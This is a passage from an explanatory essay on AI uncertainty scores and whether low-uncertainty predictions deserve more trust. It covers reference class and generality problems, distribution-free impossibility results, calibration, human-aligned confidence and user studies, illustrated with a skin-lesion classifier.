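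Training the dropout model from several random starting values and pooling the results restored much of the missing pattern. The networks' predictions agreed where data constrained them and diverged elsewhere, which supports using an ensemble.

*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) trained a tree-based model on a simple linear function, using inputs between 0 and 1. The model's uncertainty also behaved well, rising steadily from familiar inputs to ones that partly overlapped the training range, and then to inputs between 1.3 and 2, entirely outside it. But a method whose uncertainty behaves well inside the training range may not do so outside it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compared four methods that had similar accuracy and similar uncertainty bands where there were data, but visibly different bands elsewhere. A developer who tests only on familiar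 inputs therefore can't tell how a method's uncertainty will behave on unfamiliar ones.

### Ensembles and novelty detectors as repairs

The success of ensembles in regression doesn't guarantee success in classification. Suppose the clinic trains three versions of its diameter model, which all predict a 50% chance of malignancy at 6 mm but have slopes of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Diameter | Sums | Probabilities of "malignant" |
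|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.69, 0.73, 0.77 |
| 32 mm | 10.4, 13.0, 15.6 | 0.99997, 0.999998, 0.9999998 |

The sums are much further apart at 32 mm, as happens in regression. But they are all large and positive, so the probabilities are almost identical and the ensemble's variance nearly vanishes. An ensemble can only signal unfamiliarity if its members extend the pattern in different directions, so that some predict "benign". This is more likely for features that the training data left undetermined than for a trend that every member has learned.

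Language models face a similar problem when they repeat a mistake. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most of their uncertainty scores measure whether answers are consistent, not whether they are correct, so a false answer that a model keeps giving gets a low uncertainty score. Comparing several models helps detect some of these mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, which a user would be most inclined to trust, and found significantly more disagreement between models on the wrong ones. The difference shrank as aleatoric uncertainty rose, consistent with the ensemble results of Tomov and colleagues. Comparing models would still miss a mistake that they all share.

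A clinic could instead add a separate novelty detector and rely on the uncertainty score only for inputs that the detector classifies as familiar. The score then wouldn't have to measure both ambiguity and unfamiliarity, but an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily misclassified. The deepfake classifier was still right about 90% of images from unseen generators, so a detector that flagged all of them would refer nine correctly labeled images for each mislabeled one. A detector also can't show that identical-looking lesions are more often melanomas at another clinic, because no single photograph there looks new. The doctor there needs diagnoses from local patients to find that out.

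## Reliable with respect to which class of cases?

To find out how often the classifier is wrong in cases like a particular patient's, a doctor has to decide which earlier cases count as similar. Suppose the skin clinic photographs a 68-year-old patient's lesion with its new camera, and the classifier labels it a mole with an uncertainty score of 0.10. The clinic has biopsy results for 1,000 earlier photographs with that score.

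| Earlier photographs with a score of 0.10 | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| Patients over 60 | 200 | 24 (12%) |
| New camera | 300 | 9 (3%) |
| Patients over 60, new camera | 20 | 2 (10%) |

The patient belongs to all four classes. If the clinic refers everyone whose chance of a wrong label exceeds 10%, the error rate by age would lead to a referral, but the error rate by camera would not. The overlap doesn't settle the question, because two errors in 20 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Adding skin tone or lesion position would shrink the class further, down to this one photograph, whose label is either right or wrong.

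### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. It has three premises:

1. Any single case belongs to many classes.
2. The frequency of an outcome can differ between these classes.
3. The frequencies don't determine which class is the right one for the case.

"The chance that this label is wrong" therefore has no definite value until someone names a class of cases. Many philosophers consider this fatal to frequentism, which defines probability as frequency within a class. But Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that versions of rival theories have the same problem, including theories that treat probability as a physical tendency or a degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also argues that reinterpreting the probability doesn't help. A doctor who calls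 a patient's risk a degree of belief still has to know which statistics should constrain that belief.

Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This rules out "all patients", because the clinic has good statistics for a narrower class, older patients. It doesn't determine whether to group patients by age or by camera, because neither class contains the other.

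Hájek replies that probability always relates an event to a condition, so 12% and 3% are probabilities under different conditions. That removes the contradiction, but he concedes that a person who must act on one number still has to choose a condition.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) contrasts deriving individual risks from group frequencies with starting from individual risks. For the group-first approach, the commentary *P. Dawid, On Individual Risk* (2016) points to a theorem by Bruno de Finetti that justifies using the group's frequency for an individual if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probabilities. But a doctor who treats a new patient as exchangeable with earlier ones has already chosen those patients as the reference class.

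The individual-first approach relies on calibration, but many different estimates can be calibrated. In the table, estimates based only on age and only on the camera are both perfectly calibrated, yet they give this patient risks of 12% and 3%, respectively. Dawid proved in 1985 that two computable forecasts using the same information must converge if both are calibrated on every subsequence of cases that a program could select. But they converge only over an infinite sequence, and no clinic can check every subsequence. Dawid concludes that individual risk remains an elusive concept.

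Multicalibration, which is calibration over many classes at once, is more practical. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for a system that makes many predictions, although they can't solve it for one individual. If the clinic had used the new camera to photograph thousands of patients over 60, it could count the errors among them and correct any estimate that was wrong for that class. It couldn't do the same for a patient with a rare combination of features, because it would have too few similar patients to compare.

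Hu (2024) argues that a score calibrated within groups need not mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose 100 older women, 100 younger women, 100 older men and 100 younger men all get a score of 0.10, and the classifier mislabels 20 of the older women, 20 of the younger men and no one else. The error rate is 10% among women, among men, among older people and among younger people, so the score is calibrated for each of these groups. But the labels are wrong for 20% of the older women and none of the younger women. Hu calls it a "reference class fallacy" to infer a shared meaning from group calibration. Avoiding the fallacy would require calibration in every group each person belongs to, which perhaps only a perfect predictor could achieve.

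### The generality problem

Philosophers who study knowledge have a similar difficulty with process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue from three premises:

1. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs.
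2. Only repeatable types of process can be reliable, because the particular events that cause a belief happen once.
3. Every such series of events belongs to countless types, which differ widely in reliability.

Until reliabilists say which type of process matters, their theory has no implications for any particular belief. In Conee and Feldman's example, Smith looks out of a window and believes there is a maple tree outside. Her belief comes from vision, which is fairly reliable, and from recognizing maple leaves, which is more reliable. It also comes from identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable, although here the obstruction is the window.

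Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle instead of picking a convenient type for each example, it must give plausible verdicts, and it must not bring in some other standard of justification, such as "based on good evidence". They argue that no proposal meets all three.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes several replies, including Jack Lyons's, which identifies the type with the complete psychological algorithm behind the belief, together with conditions that affect how it runs, such as lighting. This reply faces a problem even with classifiers, which it should suit especially well because their developers know the algorithm exactly. The same program can have different error rates at two clinics merely because melanoma is more common at one, which has no effect on how the program processes a photograph.

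James Beebe would start with all uses of an algorithm, then choose the broadest class that contains the case and cannot be divided into parts with different reliability. In statistical terms, such a class has no grouping loss. Critics object that the division may continue until each class contains only true beliefs or only false ones, so that "reliable" just means "true". The clinic's search for ever more similar patients has the same result. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* adds that nobody can find or verify such a class with finite data, because it must be uniform under every possible division.

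Another reply relies on how ordinary people classify things. When psychologists asked people to name objects, more than 98% of answers used the same middle-level word, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". Experiments suggest that people also tend to agree when they describe how someone formed a belief. This may explain when people call a belief justified, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to group cases by age or by camera. If everyone described the process as "an AI diagnosis", older patients' labels would still be wrong 12% of the time.

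Goldman, the leading proponent of process reliabilism, doubts that we need to identify a unique type of process to judge that a process is reliable. Someone who watches a basketball player sink more than 80% of her shots can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. Similarly, a clinic can know that its classifier is usually right without settling on a class of cases, but it has to settle on one to apply a 10% referral threshold to an individual patient.

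Bishop (2010) argued that the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, not only reliabilism, because people can justify a belief by pointing out that they reasoned reliably. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes that Bishop's examples show this. The answer makes little practical difference to a doctor using an uncertainty score, because the advice to trust predictions with low scores is itself a claim about reliability.

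Choosing a class of cases also means choosing a time period. Matthew Frise points out that weather forecasting is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago, so a reliabilist has to say which period counts. A clinic faces the same choice when it decides whether to include biopsies from before its last software update.

### Global and local reliability in epistemology

Epistemologists use "global" and "local" in senses that overlap with the statistical ones. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) defines global reliability as the reliability of a type of process across all or many of its uses. Local reliability concerns getting the truth in situations closely linked to the one in question. Goldman's *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) combines both in its account of knowledge.

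In a familiar example, a driver with good eyesight looks at a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts. The driver's way of recognizing barns is globally reliable, but here it could easily have led to a false belief. A low-uncertainty label can have the same weakness if the classifier is usually right but would have wrongly given the same label to a similar-looking melanoma.

In both epistemology and statistics, a method with a good overall record can still be locally unreliable, failing in cases close to the one at hand. But in epistemology, local reliability is usually about what would have happened in nearby possible situations. A single barn sighting can be locally unreliable because there are fake barns nearby, even if the driver never meets one. Statisticians measure what did happen in an actual group, since an error rate can only be calculated over a class of cases.

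The two senses also set different standards. Reliabilists require most of the beliefs to be true, while local reliability for an uncertainty score only requires the error rate to rise with the score. If the error rate in some group rises from 40% at low uncertainty to 60% at high uncertainty, the score is locally reliable there, but few reliabilists would consider the 60% success rate at low uncertainty enough for justification. A good average can make a process globally reliable in Goldman's sense, whereas a global trust signal needs the same risk curve in every group.

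In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman argues that reliabilists shouldn't measure reliability over every possible input, because a typical AI system is reliable over a substantial local range and unreliable outside it. The skin classifier would fail on photographs of cars, but this doesn't count against its labels for moles. Buijsman finds the boundary hard to draw, however. One suggestion is to count only "normal circumstances", but these are hard to define precisely for an AI system.

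### No guarantee for a single input

Since each patient wants a reliable prediction for their own case, statisticians have asked whether any method can guarantee one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies methods that predict a range, such as "your blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 mmHg". Statisticians call the chance that the range contains the true outcome its coverage. This is unrelated to the coverage of a selective predictor.

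Split conformal prediction guarantees that its ranges contain the true value at least 95% of the time on average over patients, whatever the distribution of the data. In one version, a developer trains a model on half the data and measures its errors on 99 other patients. The range for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest of those errors. If all 100 patients come from the same population, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the range contains the true value at least 95% of the time. The guarantee could still hold if the ranges were wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for everyone else.

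The stronger guarantee would be

P(outcome in range | X = x) ≥ 0.95

for every distribution and almost every input x. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that makes this useless in practice. If the features vary continuously, any method that satisfies the guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average length at almost every input. No earlier patient has exactly the same features as the new one, so the data can't exclude the possibility that patients with nearly identical features have completely different outcomes. A method that is valid for every distribution has to allow for this. For a classifier, the counterpart of an infinite range is a list that includes each possible diagnosis at least 95% of the time.

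*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the average outcome given the input. The chance that a label is wrong is such an average, with the error indicator E as the outcome.

Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement, asking for 95% in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude method achieves this by guaranteeing 99.5% overall. Even if the 0.5% of ranges that fail all fall in one subgroup of 10%, that subgroup's failure rate is only 5%. Their main theorem is that, for continuous features, no method valid for every distribution can do essentially better than such crude methods. With normally distributed errors, the ranges have to be about 43% wider than ordinary 95% ranges, or about 78% wider for subgroups as small as 1%.

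The requirement is demanding because "every subgroup" includes groups that nobody would think to define. If a classifier mislabels 72 of 1,000 photographs, some group of 100 photographs contains all 72 errors.

A clinic can name the groups in advance, for example by age band and sex, or require 95% for every large enough set of patients who resemble each other. Barber and colleagues' method calculates the range needed for each group containing the patient and uses the widest. For the 68-year-old, it would go by the worse of the two records, so the clinic wouldn't have to choose between age and camera. But the guarantee is still an average over each group and may not hold for this patient.

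The groups also have to be simple relative to the amount of data. Barber and colleagues measure the groups' complexity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For groups defined by distance from a central point in a space of d features, the dimension is d + 1, so it is 513 if a network represents each photograph with 512 features. Under a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, a clinic with 255 or fewer labelled photographs then can't beat the crude method. With enough data, Barber and colleagues' method gives ranges close to the best of their kind.

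The other option is to assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. If outcomes change smoothly with the features, a method can approach 95% at each input as the amount of data grows. No finite dataset can confirm that outcomes change smoothly, so the doctor needs another reason to believe it.

### Calibration without assumptions

Calibration is a weaker requirement, because it only concerns the error rate among cases with the same score. But Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that some popular methods can't guarantee it for every distribution. Their results cover two-class problems, including whether a label is right or wrong.

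Suppose a classifier's scores never repeat, so the clinic has at most one outcome for each score. The clinic then can't tell whether every label has a 50% chance of being wrong or whether the score determines if the label is wrong, with right and wrong labels scattered among the scores without any pattern. An interval for the chance of error that is valid in both cases must usually include both 0.5 and the actual outcome, 0 or 1. Gupta and colleagues show that if the interval must be correct 90% of the time, its average width can't be guaranteed to fall below 0.4, however much data the clinic collects.

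A calibrated probability with a known margin of error would provide such an interval, so the same limit applies to calibration. Because Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration all give different outputs to different scores, they can't guarantee calibration with a margin that shrinks to zero for every classifier and distribution. They can still work well if the true relation between score and accuracy is close to the curve they fit, but the clinic has to assume or test this.

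Binning escapes the result by putting many cases in each class. If a bin contains n cases with error rate p̂, and there are B bins, then with 90% confidence the true error rates in all the bins are within

√(2p̂(1 − p̂) ln(30B) / n) + 3 ln(30B) / n

of the observed ones. With ten bins and an observed error rate of 10%, the margin is about 5 percentage points for a bin with 1,000 cases and 27 points for a bin with 100.

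Gupta and colleagues also prove that every perfectly calibrated classifier amounts to a division of the inputs into classes, plus the correct frequency for each class. Putting every input in one class and stating the overall frequency is enough for perfect calibration. Calibration therefore can't solve the reference class problem, because someone has to choose the classes before there is anything to calibrate.

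The bins can even remain calibrated when the population changes, if the cases are reweighted to match the new population. Suppose a bin holds 80 younger patients with 4 errors and 20 older patients with 4 errors, for an error rate of 8%. At a new clinic, half of the patients in the bin are older. Giving each younger patient a weight of 0.625 and each older one a weight of 2.5 matches the new mix and raises the estimated error rate to 12.5%. Gupta and colleagues prove that such weighting works if the weights are known and bounded, or if the clinic can estimate them accurately enough. The method also requires that patients with the same features have the same chance of error at both clinics.

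### A score for one house

A score can depend on every detail of an input even if its guarantee is only an average over many inputs. Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, propose a method that estimates how large a model's error, or loss, might be for a particular input. With a 90% target, it works as follows:

1. Take labelled examples that the original model did not train on, and divide them into two sets.
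2. Use the first set to train a second model, which predicts a whole distribution of possible losses for each input.
3. For each example in the second set, find where the actual loss falls in its predicted distribution, as a number between 0 and 1.
4. Find the level t that 90% of these numbers do not exceed. The score for a new input is the loss at level t in that input's own predicted distribution.

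If the second model is accurate, t will be close to 0.90. If it is too optimistic, t will be higher, which raises every score.

In a test on house prices, the original model valued one house at $337,830, but the house had sold for $150,000, an error of $187,830. The predicted standard deviation of the price, a common uncertainty estimate, was only $17,150. The Locus score was $188,920, which correctly indicated that the valuation could be far off.

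The score was specific to that house, but the guarantee was not. For a random house X with loss Z and score U(X), Barreto and colleagues prove that

P(Z ≤ U(X)) ≥ 0.90

Suppose 8% of the houses are on the waterfront, and the second model underestimates the loss for all of them. The guarantee still holds if the loss exceeds the score for no more than about 2% of the other houses. Every buyer of a waterfront house would then have a detailed, individual score that is too low. Barreto and colleagues prove that the 90% figure becomes correct at each input as the data grow, but only if the second model's predicted distributions become accurate. Barber and colleagues' results show that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

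The same distinction affects decisions. If a user accepts only valuations with a score of at most $70,000, at most 10% of all valuations will be both accepted and wrong by more than $70,000. If the rule accepts 20% of valuations, up to half of those could be wrong by that much. In the experiments, the share of accepted predictions with errors above the acceptance threshold was close to 10% on nearly all the datasets. Barreto and colleagues describe how to guarantee a limit on this share using another labelled set.

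Barreto and colleagues also compared how well different scores ranked predictions on 13 datasets, with the tolerance set so that about 30% of all errors exceeded it. Each method accepted about 70% of the predictions. On the house prices, 18.8% of the predictions accepted by the best version of Locus had errors above the tolerance, compared with 26.6% for a score based on predicted variance. They report substantially lower rates on every dataset, but on the "star" dataset all the methods were near 29%, hardly better than the 30% expected from accepting predictions at random.

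All 13 datasets involve predicting a number. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the method extends naturally to classification. But if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the score can only be 0 or 1. If more than 10% of the labels are wrong and the target is 90%, t equals 1, and every photograph gets a score of 1 unless the second model is certain that its label is correct. A clinic could instead rank photographs by the second model's estimated chance of error, but the Locus guarantee doesn't cover that estimate.

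## Whether a user should trust low-uncertainty predictions more

Trust is an attitude. A doctor who trusts the skin classifier expects its labels to be right. Reliance is behavior, such as sending a patient home without a biopsy because the label was "benign". Trustworthiness is a property of the classifier, whether or not anyone trusts it. A doctor may distrust a classifier and still rely on it because no dermatologist is available, or may trust one that isn't trustworthy. The usual advice is to trust low-uncertainty predictions more because they are more trustworthy, in the hope that users will then rely on the classifier more appropriately.

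### Trustworthy for making decisions

Competence-based theories of trust start from the relation "A trusts B to do X" and hold that B must at least be competent at X. In *U-Trustworthy Models*, Vashistha and Farahi (2024) drop the user A and ask when a two-class classifier B is trustworthy for a decision task X. They set three conditions. "Reliance" means that there is a best way to turn the model's scores into decisions, "competence" means that no other model would lead to better decisions, and "confidence" means that test data support the claim of competence.

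Let V(f) be the highest expected utility a user can get from model f by choosing the best threshold for its scores. A model f* is U-trustworthy if

V(f) ≤ V(f*)

for every other model f and every utility function in a stated class. The class covers tasks where the best decision is "positive" above some threshold and "negative" below it.

Vashistha and Farahi prove that a model meets this definition if it ranks inputs by their true probability of being positive. Suppose three kinds of lesion are malignant in 10%, 30% and 90% of cases, and a classifier scores them 0.01, 0.02 and 0.90. A clinic that wants to biopsy every lesion with a risk above 20% can set the threshold at 0.015 and select exactly the right lesions. Calibration is therefore not necessary. It isn't sufficient either, since a classifier that gives every lesion the overall malignancy rate is calibrated but doesn't rank them.

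But this kind of trustworthiness doesn't justify trusting low-uncertainty predictions more. The classifier labels the lesions it scores 0.02 "benign" with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 30% of those labels are wrong. It labels the lesions it scores 0.90 "malignant" with an uncertainty of 0.10, and 10% of those labels are wrong. The theorem is about ranking inputs by their chance of being positive, and a model can do that perfectly while giving lower uncertainty to the predictions that are more often wrong.

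Vashistha and Farahi recommend choosing models by AUC, which here means the chance that a positive input scores higher than a negative one. A model reaches the highest possible AUC only if it ranks inputs in the right order, but this doesn't show which of two imperfect models is better for a given task. In the paper's test on US housing data, a random forest had a higher AUC than logistic regression at predicting who owned their home (0.797 against 0.788), but a lower accuracy (73.1% against 73.6%). With the best threshold for each model, the forest was right 74.4% of the time and the regression 73.9%. Each figure has a margin of 0.4 points, so the example supports AUC only weakly.

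### Trustworthy for describing a population

Calibration matters more when someone uses the probabilities themselves. Vashistha and Farahi (2025), in *I-trustworthy Models*, consider inference tasks, such as estimating the average age of homeowners from predicted probabilities of ownership. Take 100 people aged 30, of whom 40 own their homes, and 100 people aged 60, of whom 80 do. A classifier that gives everyone a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but weighting each person's age by that probability gives an average of 45, while the owners' true average is 50.

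To rule this out, Vashistha and Farahi require the probabilities to be calibrated at every value of the features X that matter for the task, which they call local calibration. These features can include some that the classifier never used, such as a patient's age when its only input is a scan. Their local calibration error has the same form as the multicalibration error, with test functions that pick out ranges of scores and kinds of people. A version that is easier to compute draws two people at random and multiplies their residuals, Y − s, where s is the score and Y is 1 for an owner and 0 for anyone else:

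KLCE² = E[(Y − s) · k(s, s′) · l(X, X′) · (Y′ − s′)]

The weight k is large when the two people have similar scores, and l is large when they have similar features. In the homeowner example, the average residual is −0.2 at age 30 and +0.2 at age 60. If l is 1 for people of the same age and 0 otherwise, half of the pairs count, and the average product of their residuals is 0.04, so KLCE² is 0.02. If l is always 1, the residuals cancel and the result is zero, as in an ordinary calibration test.

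The null hypothesis in Vashistha and Farahi's test is that the model is locally calibrated, so a model can pass merely because the sample was small. The same is true of the tests for monotonic reliability.

The 2024 and 2025 frameworks conflict on calibration because they concern different tasks. The 2025 definition is closer to what a doctor reading an uncertainty score needs. If a two-class score is locally calibrated for age and skin tone, a label with an uncertainty of 0.10 has a 10% chance of being wrong for patients of any age and skin tone. A doctor who knows nothing else about the patient should therefore trust a label more when its uncertainty is lower. This may not hold for a doctor who has examined the patient, because the score is not necessarily calibrated for what the examination showed.

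### When the user already has an opinion

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) study a user who forms an opinion about a yes-or-no outcome before seeing the classifier's prediction. The AI confidence b is the classifier's probability that the outcome is positive, so a b of 0.05 is a very confident "negative". The user's confidence h that the outcome is positive takes a few levels, such as "low" and "high".

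A decision policy is monotone if raising either confidence never changes the decision from positive to negative:

π(h, b) ≤ π(h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

where π is 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a rational user's policy has this form. A doctor who would do a biopsy when both confidences are 0.7 should also do one when both are 0.8.

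Even when an AI's confidence is calibrated, every monotone policy can provably be worse than the best policy. For example, suppose 100 lesions are sorted by how confident the doctor and the AI each are that the lesion is malignant.

| Doctor's confidence | AI confidence 0.4 | AI confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 of 10 malignant (60%) | 2 of 10 malignant (20%) |
| High | 14 of 40 malignant (35%) | 28 of 40 malignant (70%) |
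| All | 20 of 50 malignant (40%) | 30 of 50 malignant (60%) |

The bottom row shows that the AI is perfectly calibrated. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since 40% of the low-confidence lesions and 52.5% of the high-confidence ones are malignant. But when the doctor doubts that a lesion is malignant, higher AI confidence means malignancy is less likely.

If right decisions are all that count, the possible rules compare as follows.

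| Rule for calling a lesion malignant | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence is high | 54 |
| AI confidence is 0.6 | 60 |
| Both (best monotone rule) | 66 |
| Both, or neither (best rule) | 68 |

The best rule calls a lesion malignant when the doctor and the AI both have the lower confidence, which no monotone policy allows.

The uncertainty score does not reflect the higher error rate among the lesions that the doctor doubts. The AI's label is wrong for 14 of those 20 lesions and for only 26 of the other 80. The score is 0.40 for all 100, because the AI gives each lesion a probability of malignancy of either 0.4, which it labels "benign", or 0.6, which it labels "malignant".

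A better classifier wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even if the classifier's confidence is the exact probability of malignancy given the photograph, because the doctor's opinion also depends on things the photograph doesn't show, such as the patient's account of how the lesion changed.

Calling monotone policies "rational" is questionable, because a doctor who had seen the table would be irrational not to reverse the rule for the doubted lesions. The theorem is more useful as a claim about what users can discover. Most doctors have no such table, and they couldn't tell from the number 0.6 alone that it should sometimes reassure them.

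### Aligning the AI's confidence with the user's

The conflict disappears if the chance of a positive outcome never falls when both confidences stay the same or rise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this human-alignment. In the approximate version, the chance may fall by at most α, after setting aside a share of up to α/2 of the cases at each level of the user's confidence. They prove that some monotone policy then comes within

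α · [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 · (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

of the best possible utility, where u(t, y) is the value of decision t when the outcome is y. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the maximum loss is 2.5α. With perfect alignment, the loss is zero. For violations as large as those in the table, the bound is useless. The largest fall there is from 60% to 20%, so α is 0.40 and the permitted loss is one correct decision per case. The actual loss is 0.02.

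Multicalibration is enough for alignment if it groups cases by the user's level of confidence. For the doubted lesions, the system would display 0.60 instead of 0.4, and 0.20 instead of 0.6. For the others, it would display 0.35 and 0.70. A doctor could then call a lesion malignant whenever the displayed number exceeded 0.5 and get all 68 right. The system has to know the doctor's opinion before it displays anything, so two doctors could see different numbers for the same photograph.

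To test the theory, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used existing data from 471 people who made 15,063 predictions in four tasks. Participants judged the period of a painting, whether a text was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, and whether a person earned more than $50,000. They raised or lowered their confidence in line with the AI's, as they would under a monotone policy. People assisted by the AI separated positives from negatives better than the AI did alone only in the city task, where alignment was nearly perfect.

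The comparison between tasks is weaker evidence than this suggests. Alignment was worst in the income task, with a largest fall of 0.298, but assisted users there had an AUC of 79.9%, close to the AI's 80.0%. In the painting task the largest fall was only 0.058, yet assisted users had an AUC of 82.0%, compared with the AI's 86.7%. The tasks also differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call for an experiment that varies alignment within one task.

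### A card game with adjustable alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran that experiment two years later in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They recruited 703 people for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. The player then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. About 100 people played in each of four groups, and the other 302 supplied data for recalibrating the AI.

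Three groups had the same AI, whose confidence exactly matched the share of red cards on average. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez varied the alignment by choosing which cards the players saw. In one group, they biased the sample toward the AI's confidence, so players saw too few red cards if the pile had more than the AI indicated. In another, they biased it away from the AI's confidence, and in a third they left it unbiased. The fourth group also saw cards biased toward the AI's confidence, but for this group they recalibrated the AI's confidence for each level of the player's own confidence.

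| Cards shown | Largest alignment violation | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased toward the AI | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased toward the AI, AI recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The group with the worst alignment had a lower ECE than the two groups with the best, so the problem is again not visible in the ECE. When a player's first guess was not the best one for the pile, the final guess was right at least 15 percentage points more often in the two best-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group. The statistical evidence for this difference was very strong.

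Alignment may not fully explain the better results, which could also come from advice that doesn't share the player's errors. Biasing the cards toward the AI's confidence makes the player and the AI err in the same direction. If the pile has more red cards than the AI indicates, for example, both underestimate red, so the AI can correct the player only weakly or not at all. When the cards are biased the other way, the two err in opposite directions and the AI's correction is strong.

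The theorem's mechanism can't explain much of the difference, because it limits what the best monotone policy can achieve, and that limit was nearly the same in all the groups. The players in the worst-aligned group were losing points for some other reason.

Recalibrating the AI gives a cleaner comparison because both groups saw cards chosen in the same way. Recalibration cut the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12 but raised the rate of best final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the player's first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer recalibration to help more but have not yet tested this.

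### What people do with displayed confidence

Experiments on ordinary calibration show that how much people say they trust an AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify US cities from photographs with AI advice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The three groups reported about equal trust in it. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that its confidence didn't match its accuracy.

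Their behavior differed much more. Participants adopted the AI's advice 40% of the time when it was underconfident, 57% when it was calibrated and 70% when it was overconfident. They accepted wrong advice (misuse) more often when the AI was overconfident, and rejected correct advice (disuse) more often when it was underconfident. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when it was calibrated, but by only 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident.

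This limits the claim that calibration is unnecessary for good decisions. A user who can choose the best threshold for a classifier's scores can decide just as well when all the scores are ten points too high. But these participants had no feedback to help them learn a better threshold, and they seem to have taken the scores at face value.

Telling people about the miscalibration didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three-quarters now recognized the miscalibration. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants had also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before.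 They needed to discount the AI's confidence while still following its predictions, but most did not distinguish between the two.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues gave 150 people forecasts of rain and 175 people predictions of whether a borrower would repay a loan. Calibration reduced the ECE from about 0.09 to 0.01 for rain and from 0.06 to 0.01 for loans, but it changed neither the participants' stated trust nor the correlation between their decisions and the forecasts. This seems to contradict the results above. However, a correlation doesn't change when every forecast, or every decision, shifts by the same amount, so the correlation could have missed the kind of effect that Li and colleagues found, where overconfidence raised reliance overall.

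Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues adjusted the calibrated forecasts to compensate, showing an 80% chance as about 94%. In both tasks, participants' decisions then followed the forecasts more closely than they did with calibration alone. But following a forecast more closely isn't the same as deciding better, because a good decision also depends on what is at stake. A couple planning an outdoor wedding, for example, may have good reason to cancel at a 30% chance of rain.

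How uncertainty is displayed can matter as much as the numbers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or colored highlights on uncertain words.

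| Display | Agreed with the AI | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | no significant change | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Steps of the argument | 66.9% | 24.7% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | no significant change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that the increase was confined to correct answers. Scores for the steps reduced web searches and lowered clicks on the links in the answer from 56% to 32%. But people who saw these scores searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%). None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

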